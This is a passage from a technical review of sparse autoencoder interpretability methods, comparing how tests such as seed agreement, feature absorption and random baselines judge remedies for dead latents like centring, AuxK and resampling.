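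Reconstruction quality predicted these measures poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly, while Matryoshka SAEs matched them best and had the highest F1 scores despite poor reconstruction. When the same features had to share fewer dimensions, matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the features worse, apparently because they were fitting the overlaps between features. No SAE got an F1 score above about 0.88. The information needed to do better was available, since simple classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features.

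A good result on synthetic data may not carry over to a real model. In one test by Korznikov and colleagues, all 3,200 features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three, although it explained about two thirds of the variance. On a real language model, TopK showed no such advantage. Synthetic data are better for ruling designs out, since an SAE that fails when every feature is linear is unlikely to do better on a language model.

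### Labelled concepts

For real models, researchers can test whether latents match concepts that people have labelled in the data. Simon and colleagues used 187 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins, to test SAEs on ESM3. They counted a concept as recovered if at least one latent predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues used a similar test called sparse probing. For a concept such as positive sentiment, they picked the latent whose average output differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a small classifier on that latent alone.

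These tests cover only concepts that people have thought to label. They also pick the best latent out of thousands, so a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good match by chance. And a latent may track a concept that is in the data but that the model never uses.

### Model loss with the reconstruction spliced in

The usual score for preservation is based on the model's next-token loss:

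loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

where L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is its loss when the activations are all set to zero.

This test is barely sensitive to rare features. If a feature occurs once per million tokens and losing it raises the loss on that token by 2, the average loss rises by 0.000002. In the SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained on the attention outputs of layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the reconstruction raised the average loss by about 0.008, 4,000 times as much. The score also depends only on the reconstruction, so two dictionaries that produce the same x̂ from different latents get the same score, even if the latents of only one of them match real features.

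### Agreement across random seeds

If a latent represents something real, an SAE trained from a different random seed should find it too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

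Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured agreement for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and fed them the data in the same order so that only the starting weights differed. A latent reappeared in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most were near one extreme or the other. They called latents stable if they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5%. Other SAE designs gave different proportions:

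| SAE | L0 | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 52.3% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

Training for longer did not solve the problem. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable.

The unstable latents contributed little individually. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, but switching off the unstable ones still had much less effect on reconstruction and on the model's loss. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. Descriptions of stable latents more often concerned phrases and broader meanings.

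Low agreement can have causes other than noise. If a model uses many directions that all lie in one plane, an SAE can reconstruct them from several different sets of latents in that plane, and its random initialization determines which set it learns. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to a plane. The ordinary features reappeared almost every time, and those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents varied between SAEs but occupied much the same subspace.

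High agreement between SAEs can also be misleading, because they may all share the same error. The ultra-low-frequency latents that Nanda found had nearly the same encoder direction in two separate SAEs, yet they seemed to be failures.

Dead latents also complicate the comparison. A latent that never fired keeps its random decoder direction, and in 768 dimensions its closest match among 16,384 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.15, so it counts as unstable. A remedy could therefore appear to improve agreement just by reducing the number of dead latents. A fair comparison has to report agreement among live latents separately.

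### Feature absorption

Some features occur only with a more general one. An activation that contains "dog", for example, also contains "animal". Suppose the two directions are at right angles and both have strength a. A faithful dictionary would use one latent for each, with an L1 penalty of 2λa. But the SAE can turn the "dog" latent halfway towards "animal" and give it an activation of √2a. The reconstruction is the same, the penalty falls to about 1.4λa, and the "animal" latent no longer has to fire on dogs. In a TopK SAE, this frees one of the k places.

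In feature absorption, a latent fails to fire on some inputs that contain its feature because a more specific latent represents the feature there instead. For example, an "animal" latent might fire on cats and horses but not on dogs, because a "dog" latent also encodes that a dog is an animal. The "animal" latent's top examples still look right, but anyone who relied on it to detect animals would miss every dog. Agreement across seeds doesn't reveal the problem, because training for sparsity favors absorption in every SAE.

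Measuring recall reveals absorption if the true occurrences of the general feature are known. *SynthSAEBench* arranges 10,880 of its 16,384 features in trees for this reason, and a feature can be active only when its parent is. Allowing more active latents (a higher L0) increased the SAEs' recall but lowered their precision. In a real model, researchers can look for absorption only where they already know the hierarchy, because they need a labelled general concept and a way to find the latents that stand in for it.

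Reviving latents could plausibly make absorption more common, because a larger live dictionary has more room for specific features such as "dog". None of the remedy comparisons below measures absorption.

### Coherent examples and random baselines

The most common quality test checks whether the inputs that activate a latent most strongly have something in common. People can rate this by reading the examples. Simon and colleagues used an automatic score that measures how similar the top inputs are according to a second, independent model. Another method uses one language model to describe the latent and another to predict from the description which passages activate it. Top examples reveal little about a latent's weaker activations, which are usually more numerous.

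Latents can look coherent even when the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. It scored automatic descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

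The control suggests that high scores may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has computed. In a random model, the same word still tends to produce similar activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word, and such a latent is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents in every layer of random models mostly fired on one or a few tokens, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

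Agreement across seeds did distinguish the trained network from the random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents' descriptions could still score highly.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and froze either the encoder weights or the decoder directions at random values. In a third version, the decoder directions could move, but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. Besides probing, they tested causal editing. For example, they swapped latents to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there. The results for BatchTopK SAEs were:

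| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average score for automatic descriptions was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder was kept close to its initial values. About 0.1% of latents were dead in the fully trained SAEs, compared with 0.5% when the decoder was frozen at random values and 1% when the encoder was. An SAE can therefore have almost no dead latents even if its decoder directions were never trained.

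Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that random baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, though. With three runs per setting, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The best baseline also had a lot of room to learn. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but such a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start. Random cosines in a space of 2,304 dimensions are typically only about 0.02. But when they raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. A good score on these tests therefore means little unless the same test is run on a random baseline.

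### Centring

Centring has the best evidence of any remedy. On synthetic data with 100 true features in 50 dimensions and an offset of 40, Simon and colleagues got a match score of 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. A random dictionary of that size would score about 0.35, so the uncentred SAE had learned almost none of the true directions.

On a middle layer of ESM3, the number of protein concepts recovered, out of 187, was:

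| Latents | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred SAE recovered more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. This cannot be due to luck, because the larger dictionary had more chances to match a concept by accident.

Centring also increased the number of latents with coherent top examples. On ESM3, about twice as many scored above 0.5 with centring, and on the vision model DINOv3, almost no latents had a meaningful score without it. These models have large offsets, so centring should help them most. The results don't imply that it improves the features of a language model such as GPT-2.

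Simon and colleagues also cite Saraswatula and Klindt, who found that whitening, which includes centring, improved feature quality on SAEBench, a collection of tests on language models.

### Active Subspace Initialization and AuxK

Wang and colleagues rated 50 latents from a plain TopK SAE and 50 from one with Active Subspace Initialization, without knowing which SAE each came from. The scale ran from 1, for no visible pattern, to 5, for a clear pattern without exceptions. Plain TopK averaged 3.52 and Active Subspace Initialization 3.54, which was not a significant difference. A sample this small could easily miss a real difference of half a point. If the averages are accurate, however, Active Subspace Initialization produced about twice as many coherent latents, because it kept about twice as many alive.

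Active Subspace Initialization might make an SAE miss features in directions with little variance because of where it initializes the latents. Wang and colleagues measured the reconstruction error in those directions and found it was 0.00334 with the method and 0.00350 without, so the method did no visible harm there. Few latents in either SAE pointed even slightly into those directions, so either the directions contain few features or both SAEs missed the features there.

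The same paper compares both methods with AuxK. With 32,768 latents, of which 50 were active per token, the results on attention outputs were:

| Layer and method | Live latents | Reconstruction error | Rise in model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, plain TopK | 6,932 | 0.329 | 0.0054 |
| Layer 7, AuxK | 32,670 | 0.298 | 0.0046 |
| Layer 7, Active Subspace Initialization | 27,460 | 0.289 | 0.0044 |
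| Layer 15, plain TopK | 16,624 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| Layer 15, AuxK | 32,713 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| Layer 15, Active Subspace Initialization | 32,764 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

AuxK improved on plain TopK by both measures, so the latents it revived were of some use. But on layer 7 it multiplied the number of live latents by nearly five and lowered the error by only 9%. Active Subspace Initialization lowered the error more than AuxK did, with about 5,000 fewer live latents. Across dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents, AuxK had the smallest reconstruction gain per live latent, even smaller than plain TopK's. Wang and colleagues conclude that the latents AuxK revives contribute little.

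That comparison is somewhat unfair to AuxK. A plain TopK SAE with the same number of live latents started with many more, and only the most competitive survived. Any method that keeps the weaker ones alive will lower the average quality. The comparison with Active Subspace Initialization is more informative, since that method also kept most latents alive and still achieved lower reconstruction error. Neither comparison shows whether the revived latents match real features, because reconstruction error does not measure that.

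In *SynthSAEBench*, separate AuxK losses for each group of Matryoshka latents also gave better scores than standard AuxK, especially at low L0. This is some evidence that the target of the extra loss affects the quality of the dictionary as well as the number of dead latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs also used a loss modelled on the one Gao and colleagues introduced. It counted a latent as dead after only 20 batches without firing, or about 164,000 tokens. A latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens on average would by chance go that long without firing about a fifth of the time, so the loss must also have acted on some healthy latents that rarely fire. This might have made some latents less stable, but the experiment included no SAEs trained without the loss.

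### Resampling and shrink-and-perturb

None of the quality tests above compares SAEs with and without resampling, so the only evidence on its effect is the anecdotal report from Bricken and colleagues. It is therefore still unclear whether a latent copied from a badly reconstructed input becomes a feature or just memorises that input.

If an input contains 34 orthogonal features of equal strength (34 is the average number in *SynthSAEBench*), a latent copied from it has a cosine of 1/√34, or 0.17, with each. That is about five times the typical cosine of a random direction in 768 dimensions, but far below the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues required for a match. A latent copied from a residual that contains only four missing features starts at 0.5. In both cases, the latent becomes a clean feature only if it also fires on other inputs that share one of those features and training turns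 it towards what they have in common.

A resampled latent's decoder direction may change little during training. Korznikov and colleagues found that, in one JumpReLU SAE, most decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with their starting directions after 10% of training. By then the SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. If resampled latents move as little, a latent initialized in the direction of an outlier will still point mostly in that direction.

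Anthropic's selection rule adds to the problem because it strongly favours inputs with large errors. If one token in 10,000 has an activation ten times longer than usual but the same relative error, these tokens supply half of the new latents. Scaling all activations to the same length before training would remove this bias.

A direct test would check which new text activates the resampled latents. A latent that has memorised a single input should fire only on near-copies of it, while one that represents a feature should fire on varied inputs with something in common. Agreement across seeds may not distinguish the two cases if both SAEs train on the same data, since both would tend to memorise the same outliers. To avoid this, the two SAEs should train on separate samples of text.

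No results exist for shrink-and-perturb on any of these tests. The earlier example gives some reason for concern, because the stronger noise lowered the live latents' cosine similarity with their old directions to about 0.5. The same treatment applied to the decoder would put every live latent below the 0.7 threshold, so none would count as the same feature. Further training might restore the common features, but the rare ones would need to be checked individually.

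### Whether every latent should live

Dead latents waste compute and can make the live latents less faithful. Suppose feature B is present on half of the inputs that contain feature A, and the latent for B is dead. If A's latent gives the same output every time, the direction that minimises the squared error is f_A + 0.5f_B, a mixture of the two features that has a cosine of only 0.89 with f_A. *SynthSAEBench* gives this pressure to reduce error as a reason why SAEs with fewer latents than features learn mixtures, and dead latents leave a dictionary with fewer working latents. Reviving B's latent would let A's latent return to its own direction.

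But a revived latent helps only if it learns B. It may instead fit noise, duplicate a live latent or split one feature into several narrow ones. In another simulation by Simon and colleagues, a centred SAE with 8,192 latents had a match score of at least 0.98 and fewer than 6% dead latents. If the data had the usual 100 true features, at least 7,600 of the live latents were duplicates, fragments or mixtures. The match score does not reflect these extra latents because it is calculated from only the best latent for each feature.

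Something similar may have happened on ESM3. Centring raised the number of live latents from about 1,400 of 8,192 to almost all of them, but it only doubled the number with a coherence score above 0.5, and about 3,000 latents scored close to zero. The centred dictionary was clearly better overall, even though a smaller share of its live latents was coherent.

Training can also favour latents of doubtful value. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the ones most likely to reappear in another run. After brief training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. With further training, some of its latents drifted towards directions that were less likely to reappear, presumably because these lowered the error. An SAE with no dead latents may therefore be learning directions that help reconstruction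 but would differ in another run.

Overall, the evidence favours removing the causes of death over forcing every latent to fire. A latent that stays dead after centring, at a sensible learning rate and sparsity, may have nothing left to represent. The most useful comparison would be to record which latents died and were revived, then test them separately from those that never died. If the revived latents scored no better than a random baseline, leaving them dead would make the dictionary easier to read with little loss.

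Plasticity research cannot settle whether recovered features are faithful, because its remedies are meant to restore a network's ability to learn. Sokar and colleagues judged ReDo by game scores, and Dohare and colleagues judged continual backpropagation mainly by accuracy. A network can do well on these measures whatever its revived units respond to, so good performance after a reset is no evidence that a revived unit represents anything in particular.

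The table shows how each remedy did on each test. A dash means that none of the results above covers that combination. The table omits whitening because its SAEBench result combines several tests.

| Remedy | Known directions | Labelled concepts | Coherent examples | Model loss | Seed agreement | Absorption | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | 0.97, against 0.38 without | 100 concepts, against 61 with the same 2,048 latents | Twice as many latents above 0.5 on ESM3 | — | — | — | — |
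| Active Subspace Initialization | — | — | No significant difference in 100 latents | Rise 6% smaller than plain TopK on layer 15 | — | — | — |
| AuxK | Better-targeted version improved Matryoshka SAEs | — | — | Rise 5% smaller than plain TopK on layer 15 | — | — | — |
| L1 penalty instead of TopK | — | — | — | — | 81% stable, against 52% | — | — |
| JumpReLU instead of TopK | — | — | — | — | 62% stable, against 52% | — | — |
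| SparseAdam | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Resampling | — | — | Anecdotal improvement | — | — | — | — |
| Shrink-and-perturb | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| ReDo and continual backpropagation | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
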